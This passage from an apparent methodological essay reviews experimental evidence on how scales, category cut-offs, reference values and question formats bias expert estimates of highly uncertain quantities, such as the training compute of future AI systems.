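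Drawing a curve is harder than giving a single number. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and De Haan (2022) gave each of 372 online workers one of four tools for drawing one. One group typed the height of each bar in a chart, and another set each bar with its own slider. A third group drew the outline by clicking and dragging points. The fourth used three handles to shift and stretch a ready-made single-peaked curve. The researchers modelled this last tool on the one Metaculus uses, but they didn't have its exact code.

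Each worker copied 24 distributions that were visible on the screen, so Crosetto and De Haan knew exactly what the answer should be. They scored each copy for accuracy, with 100% for a perfect match:

| Tool | Average accuracy | Accuracy on distributions with two peaks | Screens left almost untouched, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click and drag | 61% | 54% | 1.0 |
| One slider per bar | 49% | 50% | 1.5 |
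| Typed heights | 43% | 43% | 4.1 |
| Three handles (Metaculus-like) | 47% | 37% | 11.4 |

People who used the three handles also found their tool the hardest to use. The number of untouched screens makes it look a little worse than it is, because it started with a plausible curve while the others started empty, so its users could earn some money by doing nothing. The time limits of 15 or 45 seconds were also much tighter than a serious forecaster would face.

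Even so, these workers often failed to reproduce a curve they could see. A forecaster has only a vague curve in mind, and on a logarithmic axis she also has to translate it. This makes it more plausible that the mpox forecasters drew tails they didn't intend. But a clumsy tool need not distort every answer. When Crosetto and De Haan asked for forecasts of the temperature in New York on a summer day, the average answers from the four tools ranged only from 85°F to 90°F and did not differ significantly. Summer temperature is a familiar quantity with a narrow range, unlike most of the AI quantities discussed here.

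### Older experiments with odds

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants need to know how likely an operator is to make a particular mistake, and these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982), a review of how to get such estimates from experts. It describes several direct comparisons of logarithmic and linear scales. They all concern probabilities or odds, but odds, like magnitudes, have no upper limit.

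In a 1977 experiment, college students saw two-coloured sticks and judged how much more likely each stick was to have come from one population than from the other. The researchers plotted these judgements against the correct answers, which they could calculate, so the ideal slope was 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.44 on linear scales and between 0.40 and 0.62 on logarithmic ones. In a second experiment, students judged whether a lake was polluted from the number of bacteria in a water sample, and logarithmic spacing raised the average slope by 0.14. An earlier study by Goodman also found steeper slopes on logarithmic scales, 1.4 times those on linear ones.

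This is the best support for the idea that logarithmic spacing reduces compression, but it isn't conclusive, partly because a logarithmic scale can produce a steeper slope on its own. A respondent might be able to rank the cases but have no idea of their size. If she spreads her answers from 10% to 90% of the way along a scale that ends at 10,000, her highest answer will be about nine times her lowest on a linear scale, but about 1,600 times her lowest on a logarithmic scale that starts at 1. If the true values vary a lot, her answers on the logarithmic scale will look less compressed, even though she knows no more than before. The students' answers also changed with the scale's upper limit, which suggests that they were at least partly fitting their answers to the scale.

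In a 1978 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, people expressed their uncertainty less accurately on a logarithmic scale of odds than by giving plain odds. They judged quantities such as the population of Canada and expressed their uncertainty in several ways. Ranges that should have missed 5% of the true values missed 4.5% when people gave plain odds and 19.9% when they marked odds on the logarithmic scale. Ranges that should have missed half missed 53% with plain odds and 69% with the logarithmic scale.

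That experiment used a logarithmic scale for the odds, not for the population, so the result doesn't show that a logarithmic scale for magnitudes causes overprecision. But it is evidence against any general claim that logarithmic spacing suits the way people think.

In 1977, Ludke, Stauss and Gustafson ran the only one of these comparisons that used people with relevant professional knowledge. It is also the only one for which Stillwell and colleagues mention random assignment. Nurses and senior nursing students estimated how quantities such as blood pressure and birth weight are distributed in the population. One group estimated how many people out of 1,000 would fall in each of ten intervals and marked the answers on a linear scale. Another ranked the intervals, judged the ratio between neighbouring ones, and marked the ratios on a logarithmic scale. Each group had 36 participants.

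The average error per interval was almost identical for the linear method (0.071) and the logarithmic one (0.070). A version with doubly logarithmic spacing did slightly worse, at 0.081. These nurses knew the quantities well, so they may have had little error that a better scale could reduce. AI researchers may be similarly familiar with the cost of last year's training runs, but not with the computation needed for an unprecedented system.

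*Evaluation of the use of expert judgment to estimate human error probabilities* summarises the Commission's follow-up test, which compared two other procedures. In one, experts compared errors in pairs, and in the other they estimated each probability directly.

### Point estimates, spread and tails

A logarithmic scale is clearly better than a linear one for point estimates when the plausible values span more than about three orders of magnitude, because a linear scale can't record the smaller answers. Over a narrower range, such as the years until an AI milestone, the odds experiments give some reason to expect less compression from a logarithmic scale. The typical answer may not be closer to the truth, though, since the mpox medians were too low on both kinds of scale.

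It is also unclear whether a logarithmic slider is better than a text box, since neither Honda nor Simas tested one. Typing "27" for 10^27 should take AI researchers little effort, so they would probably gain less from a slider than the public would.

A logarithmic scale probably does widen people's ranges, because it makes them easy to stretch, and this could be good or bad. Dragging the upper end by a tenth of the scale's width doubles it on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and multiplies it by 16 on a scale from 1 to 10^12. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so widening them may help with questions about unprecedented systems, where nobody has data to narrow the range. It is less helpful when good data exist, as they did for the mpox totals in the final week. A question about next year's reported cybercrime losses is closer to that case, so a linear scale would probably suit it better.

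A logarithmic scale can distort estimates most in the tails, at least if the respondent draws a curve. Suppose a forecaster settles on a median of 1,000 deaths, a 5% point of 150 and a 95% point of 6,600. If the tool fits a bell curve to those points on the log axis, the chance of more than 100,000 deaths is about 1 in 32,000. If it fits a logistic curve, the chance is about 1 in 1,300, or roughly 25 times higher. The forecaster agreed to the same three numbers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the programmer's choice of curve. This choice matters most for estimates of the mean, such as expected deaths. Anyone who needs the tail should ask about it directly, for instance by asking for the chance of more than 100,000 deaths, rather than read it off a curve that the respondent set using less extreme values.

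## How much do the offered range, categories and examples shape the answer?

The designer of a question about a magnitude chooses where the scale starts and ends, how to divide it, and whether to mention a known value for comparison. Each of these choices can shift the answers. When respondents know very little, their answers may reflect almost nothing but these choices.

### Dividing a range into categories

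Partition dependence is the tendency of stated probabilities to shift towards an even spread over whatever categories the question offers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) demonstrated it in five studies. *Partition dependence in decision analysis, resource allocation, and consumer choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) details two that involved numerical ranges.

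In one study, members of the Decision Analysis Society gave probabilities for how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them chose among five categories that ran from "400 or less" to "more than 1,000". The other half had five categories that ran from "1,000 or less" to "more than 1,600", which split "more than 1,000" into four categories. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first version and 27% in the second, even though the respondents study or practise the assessment of uncertainty for a living.

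The other study asked MBA students how likely two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and the Jakarta index, were to close the year in each of four categories. One set of categories was divided at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and the other at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Each student used one set for one index and the other set for the other index, depending on the last digit of their telephone number. For the Jakarta index, the median probability of closing at 4,000 or below was 75% when that range covered three categories and 25% when it was a single category, the same answers as spreading probability evenly across the four categories. For the NASDAQ, the medians were 50% and 25%. The students' median rating of their own knowledge was 0 out of 10 for the Jakarta index and 7 for the NASDAQ.

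These students had matched the ranges to the indexes using their own telephone numbers, so the ranges carried no information about either index. The students therefore had no reason to treat them as a hint from someone who knew the subject, as respondents might reasonably do with other categories. Each cut-off was also double the one before, so spacing cut-offs by equal ratios, the natural choice for very uncertain quantities, doesn't prevent the bias.

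A simple formula describes the pattern:

stated probability = (1 − a) × belief + a × (share of the categories)

Here a is the weight on an even spread. If a is 0, the categories have no effect, and if a is 1, nothing else does. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind, which combines a person's support for an event with a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. If two groups have the same beliefs but see different categories, their answers give two equations, which is enough to solve for both unknowns:

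| Event | Share of the categories in the two versions | Median answers | Implied a | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 1/5 and 4/5 | 12% and 27% | 0.25 | about 9% |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 1/4 and 3/4 | 25% and 50% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 1/4 and 3/4 | 25% and 75% | 1 | impossible to tell |

These values give only a rough sense of scale, because the calculation treats the medians of two groups as if they came from one person. An AI researcher estimating the computation needed for an unprecedented system probably knows more than the students knew about Jakarta, but lacks the kind of past record they could have had for the NASDAQ, so a weight of one half isn't an extreme guess.

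The wording of a question can have the same effect without any list of categories. In an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, the median estimate of the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week was 30%. The median was 15% when the question was whether the hottest day would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans and mostly found the same pattern, but weaker. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that seven of the eleven effects Ding and Feldman estimated went in the original direction but were smaller. The original groups had only 20 to 74 people each, so some shrinkage is unsurprising. Nobody has run a replication of this size on numerical ranges as wide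 as those for AI. The weights in the table may also be too high.

Partition dependence persists when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure, and when they bet. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in the lower and upper probabilities. The Journalist's Resource summarises a series of studies on betting, which included a game in which 456 players bet on basketball and soccer results over several weeks, and 153 markets on economic indicators. The bias appeared in market prices as well as in individual judgements.

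### A worked example with training computation

Suppose a survey asks how much computation it will take to train an AI surgeon and offers a range from 10^24 to 10^34 FLOP, divided into five categories. A respondent who has no idea gives each category a 20% probability.

If the categories have equal width on a linear scale, each covers about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. The lowest one runs from 10^24 to 2 × 10^33, which is more than nine of the ten orders of magnitude in the range. The respondent has assigned an 80% probability to values above 2 × 10^33 FLOP, and her median is about 5 × 10^33.

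If the categories span equal ratios, each covers two orders of magnitude, and the lowest ends at 10^26 FLOP. The same respondent, who still knows nothing about the quantity, now puts 80% of her belief above 10^26, with a median of 10^29. Her two medians differ by a factor of about 50,000.

Linear categories still distort the answer when the respondent has partial knowledge. The respondent in the earlier example, whose 5% point was 10^26 and whose 95% point was 10^32, believes there is slightly less than a 1% chance that the requirement exceeds 2 × 10^33. If she gives equal weight to her own beliefs and to an even spread across the categories, she will report about 40%. With equal-ratio categories, she believes there is a 5% chance that the requirement falls in the top category, above 10^32, and the same weighting leads her to report 12.5%. That distortion is much smaller, but the reported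 probability is still two and a half times what she believes.

Equal-ratio categories are not neutral either, because they treat every order of magnitude in the range as equally likely, and the designer has to choose the range. If the designer raises the top from 10^34 to 10^44 and keeps five equal-ratio categories, probability spread evenly across them has its median at 10^34 instead of 10^29. Each order of magnitude added at one end moves that median by half an order. Both tops are defensible, since one of Cotra's readings of the human brain's "training" came to about 10^41 FLOP.

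Making the range as wide as possible is therefore not a safe default. It ensures that nobody's belief falls outside the scale, but respondents still assign probability to categories they consider impossible. A respondent who puts a weight of one half on an even split across five categories gives 10% to a category she would otherwise rule out. If the designer splits that category in two, she gives the pair almost 17%. A better approach is to leave both ends open ("less than 10^26", "more than 10^32"), record the reasons for the cut-offs before seeing any answers, and use more than one set of cut-offs.

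Another option is to ask about one threshold at a time. A question such as "What is the chance that it will take more than 10^28 FLOP?" has two possible outcomes, so the pull is towards 50% whatever the threshold. If the pull is equally strong for every threshold, subtracting one answer from another removes it:

stated chance above 10^28 − stated chance above 10^30 = (1 − a) × (belief above 10^28 − belief above 10^30)

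The respondent in the example believes the chances of exceeding 10^26, 10^28, 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP are 95%, 71%, 29% and 5%. With a weight of one half, she states 72.5%, 60%, 40% and 27.5%. The differences between neighbouring answers are half as large as they should be but in the right proportion to each other, so an analyst can recover the shape of the middle of her distribution. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* reports preliminary evidence that a correction based on this property reduces partition dependence. Subtracting neighbouring answers can't correct the tails, though, and estimates of expected harm or expected cost depend most on accuracy in the upper tail. She states a 27.5% chance of exceeding 10^32 FLOP when she believes 5%, and there is no answer for a higher threshold to subtract from it.

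### Bounded scales and open boxes

An open number box gives respondents no range to spread their answers over. It also lets them give an answer the designer didn't consider, such as the "never" that some AI researchers typed in the survey by Grace and colleagues. With a bounded slider, those researchers would have had to pick the last year available, and nobody would have known they meant "never".

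A respondent typing into a box can be wrong by many orders of magnitude without noticing, for instance by entering 26 in a box meant for FLOP when she means 10^26. Even without a range, people may start from a figure in an earlier question. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model online answers as a mixture of the person's belief, an even spread of probability, and two anchors from her previous responses. Asking about today's largest training run just before asking about the AI surgeon therefore supplies an anchor, whatever the format of the answer box.

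No experiment seems to have compared typed answers with a scale for quantities that range this widely. In Honda and colleagues' study, people who typed their answers also knew the permitted range. For specialists who are used to exponents, a text box is probably better, as long as the survey shows them the number in words and asks them to confirm it. Members of the public may need the structure of a scale, in which case the designer should find out how much the end points affect their answers.

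### What a single reference value does

Designers often give a known value to help people with an unfamiliar unit. Attari, DeKay and colleagues (2010), in *Public perceptions of energy consumption and savings*, asked 505 people online about the energy used or saved by household, transport and recycling activities, giving them a 100-watt light bulb running for an hour as the reference. Participants underestimated the energy involved in a sample of 15 activities. Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, reviewed 14 studies of this kind and found that people often overestimate appliances that use little electricity and underestimate those that use a lot, which compresses the range of their estimates.

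Critics of the survey published a reply in which they changed the reference. Some people read about a 3-watt LED flashlight bulb, some about the 100-watt bulb, and some about a 9,000-watt electric furnace. These were the median estimates, in watts, for six of the eight appliances:

| Appliance | Actual use | With 3-watt LED | With 100-watt bulb | With 9,000-watt furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 48 | 25 | 200 | 350 |
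| Desktop computer | 140 | 33 | 340 | 500 |
| Heater | 925 | 73 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Dishwasher | 1,800 | 73 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Dryer | 3,400 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Central air conditioning | 3,500 | 150 | 800 | 6,000 |

Averaged over all eight appliances, the log error of the median estimate was about −1.0 when the reference was the LED, −0.2 when it was the light bulb and +0.2 when it was the furnace. Changing one line of the instructions therefore moved the median from ten times too low to somewhat too high, so the conclusion that people underestimate energy use depends on the reference.

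The compression is more robust. If one plots the logarithms of these medians against the logarithms of the true values, the slope is about 0.4 with the LED, 0.3 with the light bulb and 0.5 with the furnace. All three are far below 1. Changing the reference moved the whole set of estimates up or down by much more than it changed their spacing. (Eight appliances are too few to make much of the differences between the slopes.)

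Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, describe two standard explanations. The first is that people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems possible, so they stop at the near edge of their plausible range. The second is that the anchor determines which facts come to mind first. For example, someone who has just considered whether Mount Everest is higher than 5,000 metres will think of mountains near that height.

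The critics favour a third account, usually called scale distortion, in which the reference changes how people use numbers but not their beliefs about the object. After people read about a 3-watt bulb, 100 watts seems like a lot, so they answer "100" for a power-hungry dryer. After they read about a 9,000-watt furnace, 100 watts seems trivial, so they answer "1,000" for the same dryer. Both groups may have the same idea of how much electricity a dryer uses.

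All of these explanations predict higher answers after a higher reference, so the energy estimates can't distinguish between them. Asking people how many laptops use as much electricity as one dryer could help. Scale distortion predicts that the reference will make little difference to their answers, because they no longer have to give a number of watts. If the reference instead changes what comes to mind, these answers may shift as well.

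Suppose two groups of AI researchers in a survey see different reference values and then give compute estimates three orders of magnitude apart. If scale distortion is responsible, the groups may not disagree about AI at all. But a reader who uses the figures to decide how much hardware to buy will be misled just as badly as if the reference values had changed the researchers' beliefs.

### When several values inform

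Brown and Siegler's experiment on national populations seems to show the opposite. Their students also saw numbers before estimating, but studying the true populations of 24 countries made them more accurate about other countries. Brown and Siegler call this seeding.

The difference is largely in what people could learn from the numbers. Twenty-four populations show both how large countries usually are and how much they vary, which is the metric knowledge the students lacked. A single value can't show variation, and it is weak evidence about the usual size. If the true values in a class have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, one value picked at random estimates the middle of the class only to within about one order. Twenty-four values estimate it to within about a fifth of an order, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of values.

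That calculation assumes the reference is picked at random, which survey designers rarely do. The LED uses less power than all the appliances in the experiment and the furnace uses more than all of them, so neither is typical. An extreme reference is less of a problem when others balance it. Countries with populations of 4 million and 212 million are both useful seeds if the respondent sees them together with some in between.

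The seeds must also belong to the same domain as the question. One country's population is good evidence about another's, but a flashlight bulb's power use is poor evidence about a clothes dryer's, even though both are measured in the same unit. The training computation of twenty recent models would be an excellent set of seeds for a question about next year's models. The same list is much less informative about the AI surgeon, because nobody knows whether such a system belongs to that class. It shows how much computation has not been enough with the methods used so far, but gives little idea of how much more it will take. All the real values also lie at the low end of the plausible range, so any value near 10^35 FLOP has to come from a theoretical argument like Cotra's.

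An accurate reference can both inform and bias the same person. An expert who doesn't know the size of current training runs should learn it before she answers, but her estimate may then stay too close to that figure. The same could happen with a past disaster in a question about deaths, or with a reference event in a survey about extinction. Both effects move the answers, so researchers could distinguish them by checking accuracy on items that the references don't mention, which is how Brown and Siegler measured improvement. For AI, a researcher could show the references to a random half of a panel and score both halves on questions that resolve within a year or two.

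### Safeguards

Welsh and Begg report that anchoring affects experts as well as novices, and that being aware of it doesn't reduce it. They recommend making people consider several values across the range of possibility, so that no single number dominates. For training computation, that would mean giving references at roughly equal ratios from the bottom of the range to the top, and clearly labelling any that are hypothetical. Giving only two references, at 10^25 and 10^26, would be a poor choice because both would pull estimates in the same direction.

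Randomising the range measures its influence directly. Suppose half of a panel sees a logarithmic scale from 10^22 to 10^34 FLOP, and the other half sees one from 10^28 to 10^40. The midpoints are six orders of magnitude apart. If the median answers are 10^29 and 10^31, they differ by two orders, so the range accounts for about a third of the answer. Applying the earlier formula to logarithms, with the midpoint of the scale in place of the even spread, gives an underlying estimate of about 10^29.5. This correction calls for caution because it assumes that the pull is the same in both groups and equally strong at any distance. If everyone sees the same range, their answers share the same bias, and averaging over more people won't remove or reveal it.

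Asking for the extremes before the best estimate is the easiest safeguard to adopt. If a respondent gives her best estimate first and then works outwards, she may stop as soon as she reaches values that seem uncertain, which makes her range too narrow. Welsh and Begg advise starting with a range that is much too wide and cutting away the parts she is sure are wrong. They also cite evidence that asking separately for the 10th and 90th percentiles works better than asking for an 80% range. Giving a best estimate first narrowed the range in some experiments and had no effect in others, but changing the order takes no extra effort.

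Welsh and Begg's computer tool, MOLE, never asks for a number. It draws pairs of values at random from a very wide starting range, and the respondent says which is closer to the truth and how confident she is. The tool then builds a range from the values her choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, Welsh and Begg found that it produced much less overprecision and more accurate best guesses than eight procedures that asked for values directly.

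Anyone who adapts this method for AI questions would have to work in exponents. Random draws from a linear range of 10^24 to 10^34 FLOP would land above 10^32 about 99% of the time, so respondents would almost never see a small value. The word "closer" is also ambiguous. If a respondent thinks the answer is 10^27, then 10^25 is closer by subtraction but 10^28 is closer as a ratio, so two people with identical beliefs could choose differently.

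## Should respondents supply values or probabilities?

Neither format is clearly better in general, and the two most direct comparisons favour different ones. Asking for values has a practical advantage for a quantity as uncertain as training computation, because the designer doesn't have to choose a range. Respondents can easily misstate their uncertainty in either format. Several remedies have worked in experiments, but nobody seems to have tried them on quantities that span orders of magnitude.

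### The same question in both formats

Take the respondent from earlier, whose median for the AI surgeon is 10^29 FLOP and whose 5% and 95% points are 10^26 and 10^32. In the quantile format, she gives the number of FLOP that she thinks the answer has a 5% chance of falling at or below, then does the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. If she types exponents, she enters 26, 27.8, 29, 30.2 and 32.

In the probability format, the survey might offer her five ranges: below 10^26 FLOP, 10^26 to 10^28, 10^28 to 10^30, 10^30 to 10^32, and above 10^32. She assigns them probabilities of 5%, 24%, 42%, 24% and 5%, and the survey checks that they add up to 100%.

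These ranges happen to suit her. A colleague who is sure that the answer lies between 10^28 and 10^30 would put all her probability in the middle range, and her response wouldn't show where in those two orders of magnitude she expects it to fall. Her five quantiles would show this, because she would choose the values herself. But quantiles give little information about the far tail, since the highest of the five is the 95th percentile. If a reader needs to know the chance of more than 10^35 FLOP, the survey can ask for that probability directly.

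A small error in a low probability can greatly change the mean of a fitted distribution. Suppose the first respondent says there is a 10% chance of more than 10^32 FLOP when she believes the chance is 5%. If an analyst fits a lognormal distribution to that answer and her median, the mean comes out about 300 times too high. In the quantile format, she would have to set her 95% point too high by a factor of seven to cause the same error. An error of five percentage points feels much smaller than an error of a factor of seven, so respondents may not take enough care with low probabilities.

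### Two direct comparisons

The best evidence for quantiles is *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 conference poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, all affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of which asked for forecasts. The forecasting questions were divided into five sets of six. Everyone answered the same two sets in the first and last of these five surveys, with the formats swapped the second time, and the other three sets in between. The quantile format asked for values at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the probability format asked for the probability of each of five ranges.

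The researchers tested whether people who forecast well on one occasion also did so on another. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles, and 17% for probabilities. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent people's results are across a set of questions (1 is the maximum), ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantiles and from 0.06 to 0.56 for probabilities.

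This is good evidence that quantile questions are better for finding skilled forecasters, but it doesn't show that they produce less biased answers. If everyone's quantiles were ten times too low, the same people could still score best in every survey.

The two formats also had different scoring rules, the S-score for quantiles and the ordinal Brier score for probabilities, which may explain some of the gap. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, when the outcome was close to what people would expect, scores in the probability format fell in a narrow band and did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities and got lucky could get a perfect score. One could check how much the scoring matters by converting each person's quantiles into probabilities for the five ranges and scoring both sets of answers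 with the ordinal Brier score.

Quantiles also confused some people. A person's five values should rise from the 5% point to the 95% point, but some respondents entered them in reverse, and others entered values that rose and then fell like a bell curve. The abstract of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more errors and signs of confusion with quantiles than with probabilities. A survey can flag values in the wrong order as people type them, but fixing the order doesn't mean a person has understood the question.

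An earlier experiment favours probabilities. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people describe their uncertainty both by finding values that matched a fixed probability shown on a wheel and by judging the probabilities of fixed values. Judging probabilities had a slight but consistent advantage. The answers were more often in a logically possible order, and the estimated quantiles were more accurate and more precise. Most participants preferred this method, and it was slightly faster.

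The two results are compatible because Abbas and colleagues looked at the quality of the answers, while the poster was about how consistently the scores rank people. An organiser choosing members for a panel on AI risk should probably use quantiles. Once the panel has been chosen, the case for either format is weaker.

Neither study establishes whether respondents should supply values or probabilities when estimating training computation. The poster's sample question is about the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, with ranges from below 80 to 95 and above. Sensible cut-offs are easy to choose there because the rate has a recent history. For the AI surgeon, reasonable designers could choose cut-offs many orders of magnitude apart, and their choice could influence the answers because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever ranges they see. That risk seems worse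 than the slight loss of accuracy that Abbas and colleagues found with quantiles, at least for respondents who understand what a quantile is.

### How wide the ranges come out

People's 90% and 95% ranges are usually too narrow, but their 50% ranges can be too wide. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Quantile Judgments of Lognormal Losses*, showed participants the losses from past typhoons and asked them to predict the losses from a future one. The losses followed a lognormal distribution. Participants' 50% ranges, from the 25% point to the 75% point, contained more than half of the outcomes, mainly because they put the 75% point too high.

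Suppose the respondent in the compute example gets her 25% point right but puts her 75% point at 10^31.2, one order of magnitude too high. By her own beliefs, there is then a 64% chance that the answer lies between the two points.

Wang and Wang's participants had data, which nobody has for AI surgeons, but the finding fits an older one in which people had less information about each question. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, cite work by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. A simple explanation is that people don't widen their ranges enough when asked for more confidence.

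The same person can therefore be underprecise and overprecise at once. The respondent's true 50% range is about two and a half orders of magnitude wide, and her true 90% range is six. If she reports a 50% range of three orders and a 90% range of four and a half, both centred on her median, the first has a 59% chance of containing the answer and the second has only a 78% chance.

An analyst who fits a lognormal distribution to the respondent's 25% and 75% points will get a mean about 3,500 times higher than one who fits it to her 5% and 95% points. Asking for all five quantiles reveals this discrepancy, which a survey asking for only one pair would miss, but it doesn't show which pair to trust.

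Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% ranges on 1,000 real-world numerical questions. No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time, and the ranges did worse as the quantities got larger. People may not show the same pattern, but this result is a reason to test human forecasters on large quantities before trusting their ranges.

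### Asking for the ends separately

The easiest remedy is to ask about each end of the range in its own question. The survey asks for a value that the respondent is 90% sure is too low, and then for one that she is 90% sure is too high, instead of asking "Give a range that you are 80% sure contains the answer". An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern describes a study that compared the two methods. Ranges from the single question contained the truth 39% of the time, and those from the separate questions 57% of the time, which is a big improvement but still far short of 80%.

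One explanation is that people draw on different evidence when they think about each end separately. The quantile format already has a separate question for each end, so it should have this advantage. For compute, the ends also need different reasoning. The requirement might be low because of a breakthrough in training methods, or high because surgery turns out to need years of practice that nobody can simulate.

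### The four-step question

The four-step question lets respondents set their own confidence level. They give the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then a best estimate, and finally the chance that the truth lies between the first two. Mandel and colleagues cite evidence that people are less overprecise when they assign a confidence level to their own range than when they build a range to fit a level they are given.

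Because different people choose different levels, an analyst has to convert the ranges to a common one. Mandel and colleagues used these formulas:

lower end = B − (B − L) × S / C

upper end = B + (U − B) × S / C

L, U and B are the respondent's lowest, highest and best values, C is her stated confidence, and S is the confidence level the analyst wants.

Advocates of the method say that giving the lowest and highest values first improves the best estimate because it makes people consider wider possibilities. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 people. Half gave their best estimate first and half gave it last. All the answers were percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Best estimates missed by about 20 percentage points on average when they came last and 22 when they came first. The difference was not significant in eight of the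 nine tests, although the three experiments together suggest a small benefit.

The order also had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on how often they contained the truth. After conversion to an 80% confidence level, the ranges contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time. The conversion explains little of this shortfall. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the converted ranges of a perfectly calibrated person with typical confidence would still contain the truth about 78% of the time.

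We can learn little from these experiments about quantities that span many orders of magnitude, because the answers were all between 0% and 100%. At least the formulas need to change for such quantities. Suppose the compute respondent gives 10^27 as her lowest value, 10^31 as her highest and 10^29 as her best estimate, with 73% confidence, which is what her beliefs imply. If the analyst puts the raw FLOP values into the formulas to get a 90% range, the lower end is negative.

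Using exponents solves that problem and gives a range from about 10^26.5 to 10^31.5. Her real 90% range runs from 10^26 to 10^32, so the converted range falls half an order of magnitude short at each end. This happens because the formulas assume that confidence grows in proportion to width, while under a bell curve each equal increase in width adds less confidence than the last. An analyst who wants a much higher confidence level than respondents chose should fit a bell curve to the exponents, or ask respondents for the 5% and 95% points directly.

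Another adaptation is to ask for factors. After giving a best estimate, respondents answer two questions: "How many times higher could the answer realistically be? How many times lower?" A respondent whose best estimate is 10^29 can say 10,000 times higher and 100 times lower, which gives a range from 10^27 to 10^33 that "plus or minus" can't express.

Asking for factors requires asking for the best estimate first, which goes against the usual advice. Mandel and colleagues' results suggest that the disadvantage is small. Some members of the public may also confuse "100 times lower" with "100 lower", so survey designers should show respondents the resulting range and ask whether it looks right. No experiment seems to have compared asking for factors with asking directly for the ends of the range.

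### Repeated comparisons

More-Or-Less Elicitation is a tool that asks people which of two random values is closer to the truth. Welsh, Begg and Michael Lee first tested this version in 2008, when they showed 36 students pictures of 100 to 300 circles. Each student estimated the number of circles in four ways. Three asked directly for a lowest and highest value. One of these asked for a best guess first, and another showed the student more extreme values and invited her to revise her answers. The fourth had the student compare ten pairs of numbers from 0 to 400 and say each time how confident she was.

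If a student was certain that 135 was closer to the true value than 150, the program ruled out everything above their midpoint, 142.5. If she was 75% confident that 105 was closer than 130, it gave a weight of 0.75 to the remaining values below 117.5 and 0.25 to those above it. After ten comparisons, the values that had not been ruled out made up her range.

| Method | Average confidence in the range | Ranges that contained the truth |
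|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest | 75.5% | 27.1% |
| Best guess, then lowest and highest | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest, then a chance to revise | 72.7% | 28.5% |
| Ten comparisons | 100% (assumed) | 90.6% |

The comparisons produced much wider ranges, which accounts for part of the improvement, but the central estimates were also better. Their correlation with the true number was 0.64, compared with roughly zero for the other methods.

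Some of this advantage may come from the set-up. The range of 0 to 400 gave students some information about the answer, although 98% of the estimates from the other methods also fell inside it. Students also looked at the circles for longer while making the comparisons. The method was tedious enough that it accounted for 18 of the 20 trials the researchers discarded because students misunderstood the instructions or gave deliberately wrong answers.

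This method is a version of the probability format. Someone who is 75% confident that the answer is closer to 105 than to 130 is saying that there is a 75% chance that it is below 117.5, the midpoint. The program picks the thresholds at random, so no single threshold is put to every respondent.

"Closer" is ambiguous for compute, so it would be clearer to ask whether the answer is above or below a single value, such as 10^29 FLOP. The starting range is harder to set. Welsh and Begg knew that every picture had between 100 and 300 circles, but nobody knows comparable bounds for the AI surgeon's training compute.

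### Stacking balls in columns

In graphical methods, respondents build a picture of their beliefs instead of typing numbers. An online experiment with 619 adults tested a simple version. Participants saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10 in quick succession, then predicted a new set of 100 from the same source. One group stacked 100 virtual balls in ten columns, one for each number. Another group imagined the new set ordered from smallest to largest and gave the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th balls.

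The stacking group used a probability format, since each ball represented a 1% chance, while the other group stated quantiles directly. On average, the quantiles from the stacked balls were off by 0.94 and the directly stated ones by 2.09. Only about 40% of the direct answers were in a possible order, and even among those, the average error was 26% larger than with the balls. Ranges that should have covered 80% of the numbers covered 82% when people stacked balls and 48% when they stated quantiles.

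These differences are large, but the task was ideal for stacking. The ten columns matched the ten possible values exactly, the numbers spanned only one order of magnitude, and the participants had just seen the distribution they were describing. A forecaster thinking about an unprecedented system has no such distribution to remember.

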